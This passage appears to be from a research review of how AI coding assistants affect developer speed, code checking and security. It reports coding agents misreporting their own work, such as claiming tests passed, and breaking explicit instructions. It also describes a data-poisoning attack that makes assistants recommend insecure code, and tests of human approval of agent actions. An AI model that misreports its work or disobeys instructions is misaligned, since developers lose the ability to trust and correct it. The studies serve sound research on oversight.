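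Sixteen people is also a small sample to generalise from. Three-quarters of them were slower with AI, so one or two unusual people do not explain the result, but another sample might differ. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data on the assumption that the effect varies between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, results from repeated trials could range from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The width of that range depends heavily on the assumption, but it is still a good reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a fixed property of the tools.

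The evidence that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown is mixed. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and METR's introductory call lasted just 30 minutes, but developers with and without earlier experience had similar slowdowns. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks also made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use worked faster with AI. This could reflect greater skill with the tool or a declining ability to work without it, and one person's results are not enough to tell which.

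The measurements hold up fairly well. Developers reported their own times, but on tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by reported time. The recordings also showed developers using AI on tasks where it was forbidden (three cases in 54 recordings) and not using it on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Both make the two groups more alike, so they would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

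The setting limits the result much more. Becker and colleagues think that AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Peng and colleagues measured their large time saving on a small new program that only had to pass its tests, whereas METR's developers usually also had to satisfy a reviewer. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* indicates how much reviewers can require beyond passing tests. Project maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.

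### The second trial and the people it lost

In 2025, more open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which started in August 2025 and used the same basic method as the first. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid participants $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

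AI changed task time by an estimated −18% among the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% among the new ones (−15% to +9%). A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 82 minutes in the first group and 96 in the second. Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate establishes a speedup by itself. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks that a real speedup is likely and that these figures probably understate it, because the trial lacked many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

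Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. The lower pay probably discouraged others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

A hypothetical example shows how such choices can change an estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them but reduces the other four to 40 minutes each. Across all ten, it cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 760, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven would take 700 minutes by hand and 640 with AI, a saving of only 9%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for those seven tasks, but the estimate still omits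 the other three.

More tasks dropped out after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If the unfinished tasks would have taken the longest without AI, leaving them out made work without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for 15 minutes. The task took 25 minutes of the developer's attention but 65 minutes from start to finish. If it would have taken 60 minutes by hand, AI reduced the time by 58% on the first measure and increased it by 8% on the second. Several participants told METR they had trouble reporting their time when they worked this way. Others said that the quality of the code, or the amount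 of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI, in which case the times are not for equal work.

METR believes the speedup is real because of the likely direction of these biases and its conversations with participants. The conversations are weak evidence, since developers in the first trial mistakenly reported a speedup. Turning down paid work is a stronger sign of how much people value AI than what they say in an interview. But they may value it for reasons other than speed, as most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average.

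A speedup is still plausible because the tools had improved a great deal and the estimates moved in the expected direction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The fuller account more cautiously describes the data as very weak evidence about the size of the change.

### Measuring speed when people will not give up AI

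METR has since tried two methods that do not require anyone to work without AI. One was a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and managers, which it published in May 2026 as *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. Asked how AI had changed their work, the workers gave a median answer of three times as fast. Their median answers about the value of the work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

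A large speedup from AI can add little value when the work is unimportant. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but might not have built it at all without AI. Counting all the hours it would have taken by hand as time saved exaggerates the benefit.

Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of about 1.3 in March 2025. At that rate, work of equal value would take roughly 23% less time. The developers in METR's first trial believed they were saving a similar amount of time that spring, but METR measured a slowdown. The comparison is loose, since the survey reached different people and asked about value rather than speed.

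METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, which may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious. METR leans slightly towards the view that they were more accurate. It also looked closely at the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it judged both claims to be exaggerated.

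As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is the only study to compare perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The evidence for a gap of about 40 percentage points therefore comes from 16 developers using the tools of early 2025. People using today's agents may overestimate their gains by more, by less or not at all.

The other method was an experiment in which everyone used AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

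This design removes much of the bias that affected the second trial. Participants could not withhold the tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to refuse to take part to avoid working by hand. The pilot also counted only active human time, so the minutes when an agent worked alone were excluded from the start. But it answers a narrower question. The factor of 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another on a single task, and it can't be used to estimate how long people would have needed without AI. The task also had an unusually clear measure of success, the running time of a script, and developers have nothing comparable when they review an ordinary change.

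### Misjudged speed and misjudged correctness

Developers in the first trial were wrong about how much time AI saved them, but nothing in the trial suggests they were also wrong about the quality of its code. They rejected more than half of what Cursor generated, and their finished pull requests looked about as good with AI as without it.

The two judgements also depend on different evidence. To know whether AI saved time, a developer would have to see the same task done without it, which never happens in ordinary work. Developers have more chances to discover a mistake in their code, because they can run it, test it or show it to a colleague. A reviewer may point out a bug, but is unlikely to point out that the work would have been faster by hand.

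How accurately developers judge the time an AI tool saves doesn't show how well they judge the correctness of its code. A developer could spend 50 minutes getting the tool to reject expired discount codes, wrongly believe this was faster than writing the code by hand in 40, and still notice that the tool had used the wrong time zone. Another could estimate the time saved correctly but miss that error. To measure how well people judge correctness, researchers have to compare their confidence with the actual errors in the code, as some software security experiments have done.

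Mistaken beliefs about speed could still weaken oversight by making deadlines too short. If a manager believes, as METR's developers did, that a 100-minute task now takes 80 minutes, and sets deadlines to match, a developer who needs 119 minutes is 39 minutes short. The developer may then cut checking, one of the few parts of the job that can be skipped without anyone noticing straight away. METR's developers were under no such pressure, since they chose their own tasks and earned the same hourly rate however long they took.

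## How closely developers check what the assistant gives them

Most logs from AI coding tools record whether a developer accepted the code but not whether they read it. To measure checking, researchers have to watch developers work, as METR did with screen recordings, or ask them to describe what they did. Other researchers have examined how people check AI code and how that changes when an agent does more of the work.

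### What happens after a suggestion appears

For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers complete tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot and then watch recordings of their sessions. Copilot's log divided each session into short stretches, such as the time between a suggestion appearing and the programmer accepting it. The programmers labelled 3,137 of these stretches by activity, such as checking a suggestion, editing it, testing code or writing a prompt.

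One label was for accepting a suggestion intending to check it later. This could make code easier to review, because Copilot showed suggestions in a single colour and accepting one turned on the usual colour coding. When Copilot offered one line at a time, a programmer might also accept several lines and then judge them together. A log that measures time only up to acceptance leaves out this later work. Using the labels nearly doubled the researchers' estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with Copilot.

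*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that developers spend more than half their time evaluating and editing AI output. That figure includes time spent fixing the output as well as checking it. It may also leave out some quick checks, because a programmer who glanced at a suggestion and then typed new code had to label the whole stretch as writing.

How developers check suggestions also depends on whether they already know what they want. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes. In what the researchers call acceleration, the programmer knows the next step and uses Copilot to get there faster. They check the suggestion by glancing at it for the expected structure and familiar function names. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed,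 so they write an explicit prompt, compare several suggestions and run the code.

Programmers who only glance at a suggestion compare it with the code they had in mind, so they will tend to miss any error they would also have made. For example, a programmer who has not thought about time zones could accept a date check for expired discount codes without noticing that it uses the wrong time zone.

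Developers check suggestions more when they are exploring, but they know less about what they are checking. In a scenario that Barke and colleagues based on their observations, a newcomer to data science trusts Copilot's suggestions for a chart partly because the first three look alike. The same model wrote all three, so their similarity is weak evidence that they are correct. The newcomer also runs the code and looks at the chart, which is a much better check.

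### Why an acceptance rate measures neither trust nor accuracy

The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that a developer accepts. It depends on how many suggestions are good and on how well the developer tells good ones from bad:

*acceptance rate = share good × share of good ones accepted + share bad × share of bad ones accepted*

Very different situations can produce the same rate, as three invented developers show. Each sees 100 suggestions and accepts 40.

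| Invented developer | Good suggestions | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a weak tool | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Fairly careful, with a better tool | 80 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| Accepts at random, with a weak tool | 40 | 16 | 24 | 60% |

The second developer turns down 44 good suggestions, which is quite possible in practice. A correct suggestion can do something the developer does not need yet, or take longer to read than to type.

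The acceptance rate doesn't measure trust either, because developers often accept code they later remove. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study of an AI code generator for IT automation in which users deleted 18% of the code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. Mozannar and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 Copilot users in which acceptance rates correlated reasonably well with how productive people felt, but METR's first trial showed that developers can feel faster while working more slowly.

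Developers' satisfaction is no better as a substitute. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon and found that 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34.

With agents, researchers can measure how much of the code survives into the project's history, which is closer to a final decision. In *SWE-chat*, the analysis of real agent sessions, 59% of agent-written code survived. The figure was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code and 56% where people and agents both contributed. An earlier release of the data, with about a third as many sessions, gave an overall figure of 44%.

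A security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code of developers who left the writing to the agent as in the code of those who wrote jointly with it. This makes it less likely that the first group received better code, and more likely that they checked it less. But the comparison is not conclusive, because people may give agents different kinds of projects from those they work on jointly.

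### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, the agent took about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and produced 2,400 words of output between one prompt and the next. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, according to an AI model that classified the transcripts.

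Reading every line as it appears is hardly practical at that pace. Developers can instead approve a plan before the work starts, approve individual actions along the way, or judge the result at the end. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

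Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, for the same reason that an acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. Rejecting a plan doesn't always mean the user found an error either, since they may just prefer another approach.

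To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in this test, and it published the results to support a product change.

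The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so developers at work may be more careful, but they would have to be far more careful for step-by-step approval to be a dependable check. Fewer developers now see these requests, because in August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In those sessions, users see a request only when the classifier has blocked an action and the agent cannot find another way forward.

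Even before that change, experienced users approved fewer actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one prompt and the next.)

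Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to correct the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users' interruptions follow the same pattern, they stop the agent to inform or correct it in only about 3% of turns. The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who distrust it are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

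Among other customers, who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Part of the reason is that longer tasks have more steps to approve. People may also have checked some of this work later, outside the data Anthropic could see.

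### Judging the finished work

Developers who don't check each of the agent's actions can still examine the result, and many respond critically to it. In *SWE-chat*, users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted it in another 4.5% of turns. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when it wrote less.

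In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what such complaints were about in 20,574 sessions, some of them from *SWE-chat*. They used an AI model to help identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. Only 18% involved faulty code. An episode could belong to more than one category.

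In 23% of episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming that tests had passed when they had not. The overall rate of episodes fell over time, but those in which the agent misreported its work or disobeyed instructions made up a growing share. Misreporting is a particular problem for developers who judge finished work, because the agent's summary is the quickest thing to check. A developer who reads in the summary that expired discount codes no longer work, but doesn't try one, hasn't checked whether the code does what the agent says.

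Tang and colleagues also found that 91% of visible fixes came after the developer pushed back, while agents corrected themselves in 3%. They conclude that safety currently depends on developers' attention. That may be right, but the 91% is partly a result of the study's method. The researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected, so an agent that noticed and fixed its own mistake first would usually not appear in the data. They also saw a fix in only 9% of episodes, since people rarely tell an agent that something now works.

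The study can't show what share of errors developers caught, because developers don't complain about errors they don't notice. Counts of defects found in review have the same limitation.

### What developers report and what logs record

Many developers say they check AI code thoroughly. Three-quarters of those in METR's first trial said they read every line, and one developer whom Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed said of AI-written code, "I triple-check it". Engineers also report that checking takes up more of their work than before. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. The engineers described a shift from creating code to verifying it, and 82% said they spent less time writing code.

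Checking can take up a larger share of an engineer's time without taking more hours. Suppose an engineer spends six hours writing code and two hours checking it, and AI then cuts the writing to three hours. Checking rises from 25% to 40% of the total but still takes two hours. If the tool also produces more code, each line gets less attention than before.

Sergeyuk and colleagues, several of whom work at JetBrains, compared a survey with logs from the company's code editors. The logs ran from October 2022 to September 2024 and covered 400 developers who adopted the company's AI assistant and 400 who never used it. Each month, AI users typed an average of 587 more characters than the month before, while non-users typed 75 more. Monthly deletions, which include backspaces and undos, rose by 102 each month among AI users and by 7.6 among non-users.

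For every 100 extra characters typed, AI users made about 17 extra deletions and non-users about 10. AI users may have been revising more, which would fit with careful checking, but the logs don't show whether a deletion removed a rejected AI function or a typing error. AI users typed much more than before but started the debugger, a tool for tracing faults step by step, about as often. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that these developers caught errors earlier, but the logs are also consistent with developers investigating less of their code.

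Half of the 62 developers in the survey said AI had not changed how often they edited their code. The researchers see a gap between what developers do and what they notice, but the evidence for it is weak because the survey and the logs covered different people. Only 67 of the 1,231 people invited completed the survey, and all of them had previously told JetBrains that they used AI tools. The 400 AI users had also chosen to adopt the assistant and were more active from the start.

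### Whether AI use weakens the ability to check

Developers have to understand code to recognise errors in it, and they often learn to understand it by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help interferes with this learning. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete and correct solutions.

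Afterwards, all the participants took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do, and finding errors in code. None required writing code, because Shen and Tamkin consider that skill less important for supervising AI and did not want small typing mistakes to affect the scores.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01). That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

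The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill closest to checking AI code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own, which likely explains the wider gap.

Scores varied widely within the AI group. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six styles of use.

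| Style of use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
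| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. By a rough calculation from the other results, people without AI averaged about two-thirds, so the first 12 did about as well. But participants chose how to use AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so the table can't show that a developer who changed style would learn more. Each row also covers only two to seven people, which makes the exact scores unreliable.

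Random assignment makes the overall result stronger evidence. The result does not seem limited to beginners. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Even experienced programmers are novices with an unfamiliar library, and new libraries appear all the time.

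A lower quiz score does not show that developers would catch fewer errors. Nobody in the trial reviewed an AI-written change to a real product, where they could have run the code or looked up how Trio works. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap in scores would last.

### Experienced developers and years of practice

Some evidence suggests that people who already have the relevant skills keep deliberate control over agents. In *SWE-chat*, the most common type of user had a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. This was true even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. The data come from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions, and these developers may be more careful than most.

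Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions compared users by their apparent expertise in the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 15% of those with apparent experts still ended in success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices were also about three times as likely as everyone else to give up on a troubled session with no code written.

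The comparison is partly circular. An AI model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based partly on whether the user corrected the agent, so people who corrected the agent well were more likely to count as experts. Passing tests also can't reveal errors that both the tests and the user missed.

These findings are compatible with Shen and Tamkin's result because their trial measured how people acquire a skill, while the session data mostly reflect how people use skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage logs cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learn. Sergeyuk and colleagues, for example, followed developers for two years, but a count of deletions does not show whether they became better or worse at finding errors.

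Other studies of learning suggest that the effect depends on how people use the help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the study links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The study suggests that these competitions, which do not allow AI, select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

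The gap that Shen and Tamkin measured could shrink or grow over years of work. A developer who learned little about Trio in half an hour may learn it properly the first time a Trio program fails at work. But if they ask an agent to fix it, they may again learn little. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow developers for years and regularly test how well they find known errors without AI.

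## Experiments that test whether developers notice faulty code

To measure what share of errors developers catch, researchers need to know which code is wrong. Security experiments make this possible because their tasks are prone to well-known vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. An online shop, for example, might look up a discount code by inserting whatever the customer types into a database command. A customer who types part of a command instead of a code could read or delete other people's records. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands, and prevent it by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately. The unsafe version works for honest customers, so a developer who only checks that the discount applies won't notice the problem.

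Some experiments compare code written with an AI assistant to code written without one. These comparisons show whether the finished code is safer, but they don't separate two factors in the formula for escaped defects: how often the assistant's code is faulty and how often developers miss the fault. Other experiments give people an assistant that the researchers know will recommend bad code, and record who accepts it.

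Comparing how often developers produce vulnerable code with and without an AI assistant doesn't show how well they catch its faults. Suppose developers working alone leave a certain vulnerability in 20% of their solutions. If an assistant introduces it 40% of the time and developers catch half of those cases, 20% of their solutions are still vulnerable. The comparison shows no effect of AI, although developers missed half of the assistant's faults. If a better assistant introduces the vulnerability only 10% of the time and developers accept everything it writes, AI appears to halve the vulnerability rate even though developers catch none of its faults.

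### Code written with and without an assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested 47 people, 85% of them students, on short programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and knew the tasks were related to security. People with the assistant produced secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed. The figures below include some secure solutions that did not fully work.

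| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Add a digital signature to a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The C task is a poor test of reliance on AI because the assistant often answered in the wrong programming language and nobody copied its output directly.

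Perry and colleagues describe the overall difference as significant, but the result of their statistical model of all five tasks falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.056). In that model, access to the assistant cut the odds of a secure solution by nearly half, with a 95% confidence interval from a cut of about 70% to no effect. The database result is also doubtful. The text of the paper reports SQL injection in 36% of solutions with AI and 7% without, which is a significant difference. But the paper's breakdown of the answers puts the figure without AI at 21%, which makes the difference no longer significant.

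Participants often tested only whether the code worked. One added a missing line to a signing function from the assistant, wrote tests to check whether it signed messages correctly, and submitted it when the tests passed. The function worked but was insecure. On most tasks, participants with security experience copied fewer of the assistant's suggestions than the others did. On the database task, they copied about 7%, compared with 25% for everyone else.

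A longer assignment produced a more reassuring result. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which mistakes in handling memory are common and often dangerous. Half of the 58 people who submitted code had suggestions from a less powerful Codex model. Another 47 were randomly assigned to a group but never finished, which may have made the two groups less comparable.

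For functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a program, Sandoval and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line of code (p = 0.04). They narrowly failed to rule it out for functions that also passed their tests (p = 0.06), although the AI group averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line. The AI group also wrote about 13% more code, so an equal rate per line would have meant about 13% more bugs in total.

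In the AI group, 63% of the bugs were in code that students wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted. Whether 36% is high depends on how much of the code came from suggestions. One second-year student in this group submitted a function that passed the basic tests but contained three weaknesses, the worst of which allowed a long item name to overwrite other parts of memory.

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, asked 25 people, mostly graduate students, to write secure solutions to two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. A solution scored 100 if it had none of the vulnerabilities on a list and 0 if it had all of them. The average score was 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without.

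Solutions to the harder problem, which involved processing a file of transactions, were more secure with Copilot, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one, a sign-in function. Many of the vulnerabilities on the list were memory errors, so the result for the harder problem fits the findings of Sandoval and colleagues. But that result comes from only 18 working solutions, divided between people with and without Copilot.

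In the most recent and largest of these comparisons, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited developers through the freelancing site Upwork and analysed 159 of them. Of these, 53 used the free version of Google's Gemini, 53 used the paid version and 53 used no AI. The developers built part of a website where users log in and keep a list of links. The researchers instructed all of them to pay attention to security and checked each working solution for five vulnerabilities.

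On average, developers avoided 1.8 of the five without AI, 2.1 with the free version and 2.3 with the paid one. These differences are not statistically significant. Jost and colleagues also excluded 30 people who had not used the tools they were supposed to, which may have made the groups less alike.

### Why the results differ

The effect of AI assistance on security varies with the kind of vulnerability. The Gemini study shows this most clearly because the developers and the model were the same for every vulnerability. Without AI, 40% of developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those using the free version and 20% of those using the paid one. SQL injection was also less common with AI. But in every group, between 93% and 96% of developers left the website open to forged requests, in which another site makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.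 Researchers would probably have concluded that Gemini helps if they had tested only password storage, but would have found no effect if they had tested only forged requests.

Differences between models also affect the results, but a more capable model is not necessarily better at the particular security problem in the task. The Codex model that Perry and colleagues used was more powerful than the one in the shopping-list experiment, yet their participants did worse with it than without it. The effect also depends on how the model's code compares with what people would have written alone. Asare and colleagues cite earlier research in which Copilot by itself produced insecure code about 40% of the time. That rate would make a careful expert's code less secure but might make a beginner's more secure.

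Experience may help people use an assistant safely, though the evidence is mixed. In the Gemini study, developers who had programmed for longer wrote more secure code. For each additional five years or so, the odds of avoiding a vulnerability rose by 43% according to one passage in the paper and 23% according to another. Several experienced developers said they used what they knew to test and correct Gemini's suggestions. However, people with security training or experience scored slightly lower than people without it (1.95 compared with 2.20), though this difference could be due to chance.

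Asking developers for secure code has a clearer effect. In an experiment that predates ChatGPT, none of the students stored passwords securely unless the instructions told them to. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the task with 21 students and 80 freelancers in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (2026). They randomly assigned each participant an instruction to store the password securely, an instruction to use AI, both or neither.

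Among the freelancers, the security instruction significantly improved the code, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect. Freelancers who received both instructions scored higher than those who did not use AI. However, some of the other freelancers had chosen whether to use AI, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who avoid it. Many participants without a security instruction focused on making the code work, whether or not they used AI.

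Differences in what participants were told cannot explain the whole disagreement between studies. Perry and colleagues told participants that the tasks concerned security and still found worse results with AI. Sandoval and colleagues advertised their study as research on how an AI model affects code writing, and found little difference. The early experiments had samples of 25 to 58 people, so chance could explain part of the gap between them.

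### Confidence compared with actual security

A developer who doubts a piece of code can make up for weak checking by testing it further or asking for help. This works only if people feel less confident when their code is faulty. Perry and colleagues tested this by asking participants how secure they thought each answer was. METR's first trial did not test it.

On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than people without it did, although their answers were secure less often on four of the five. Among people with the assistant, those who gave insecure answers trusted it more to write secure code than those who gave secure ones. On the task of opening files from one folder, people with insecure answers rated that trust 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among people with secure answers. On the signature task, the averages were about 3.5 and 1.0.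 The averages for secure answers come from few people, only about four on the file task and one on the signature task.

The Gemini study found high confidence in every group. Developers rated the security of their solutions at 5.2 out of 7 without AI, 5.4 with the free version and 5.5 with the paid one. On average, their solutions avoided only about two of the five vulnerabilities. Gemini therefore seems to have added little to developers' existing overconfidence.

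Lack of awareness partly explains this. Only four people mentioned protecting the site against forged requests, and people rarely doubt their defence against an attack they have not thought of. Lack of knowledge can also increase trust in AI. One Gemini user trusted the code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure, though 41 said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could check them.

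Developers can also find a task easy without being confident that they understand the code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with deliberately faulty assistants, in which ten professionals who had a code-writing tool were asked about a task that involved looking up internet addresses. All ten rated the task as very easy, and seven had submitted code that an attacker could exploit. Their confidence that they understood the code was low, but this did not lead them to find the fault.

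### Assistants altered to give bad advice

Researchers who choose the fault themselves can separate how well people check from how often the assistant is wrong. Anthropic did this by replacing one of Claude Code's permission requests with a dangerous command. Oh and colleagues did it with code by imitating a poisoning attack. Attackers plant insecure examples in the public code that a model learns from, so that the model recommends them whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

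Thirty professional developers from three companies took part, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten had a tool that wrote blocks of code from a description, ten had a code-completion tool, and ten had no AI. None of the developers knew that the tools were faulty. They had to encrypt social security numbers, search a student database and look up internet addresses, and the code the tools suggested for these tasks contained four faults.

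One fault was an encryption key written into the program, where anyone with the code could read it. Another was an encryption method that leaves patterns in the data visible. The others were SQL injection and command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer.

| Fault | Accepted from the code-writing tool | Accepted from the completion tool | Same mistake without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
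| Key written into the program | 90% | 40% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 30% | 20% |

People with the completion tool accepted fewer of the planted faults because most of them began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete piece of code. The difference did not come from more careful checking. Counting both the planted faults they accepted and their own mistakes, 80% left a fixed key in the program and 80% left the database open to SQL injection.

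The individual results for the code-writing tool give a rough catch rate of about 8%. Ten developers each faced four faults, which makes 40 cases. In four of these, the developer did not use the tool's code, either to avoid being steered towards its solution or because they doubted it would work. Developers repaired the fault in three of the other 36 cases. In one more case, a developer tried to replace the fixed key but ran into errors and, short of time, accepted it.

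This estimate comes from only ten people and would probably differ for other faults. Oh and colleagues also did not measure how often developers rejected good code, so there is no matching false alarm rate. One developer avoided three of the four faults mainly because he distrusted the tool in general, which would have led him to reject good suggestions too.

The tool made no difference for SQL injection, since nine out of ten developers working without AI also made the mistake. Developers with the tool were unlikely to notice a fault they would have written themselves, as are programmers who only glance at a suggestion.

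Twelve of the developers worked in security, but they did not do clearly better than the others. None of the eight of them who had an AI tool used a secure key. Most knew about the general dangers but not how to encrypt safely in practice, and they said they had focused on making the code work in the time available. Years of programming experience were not significantly related to accepting the planted faults.

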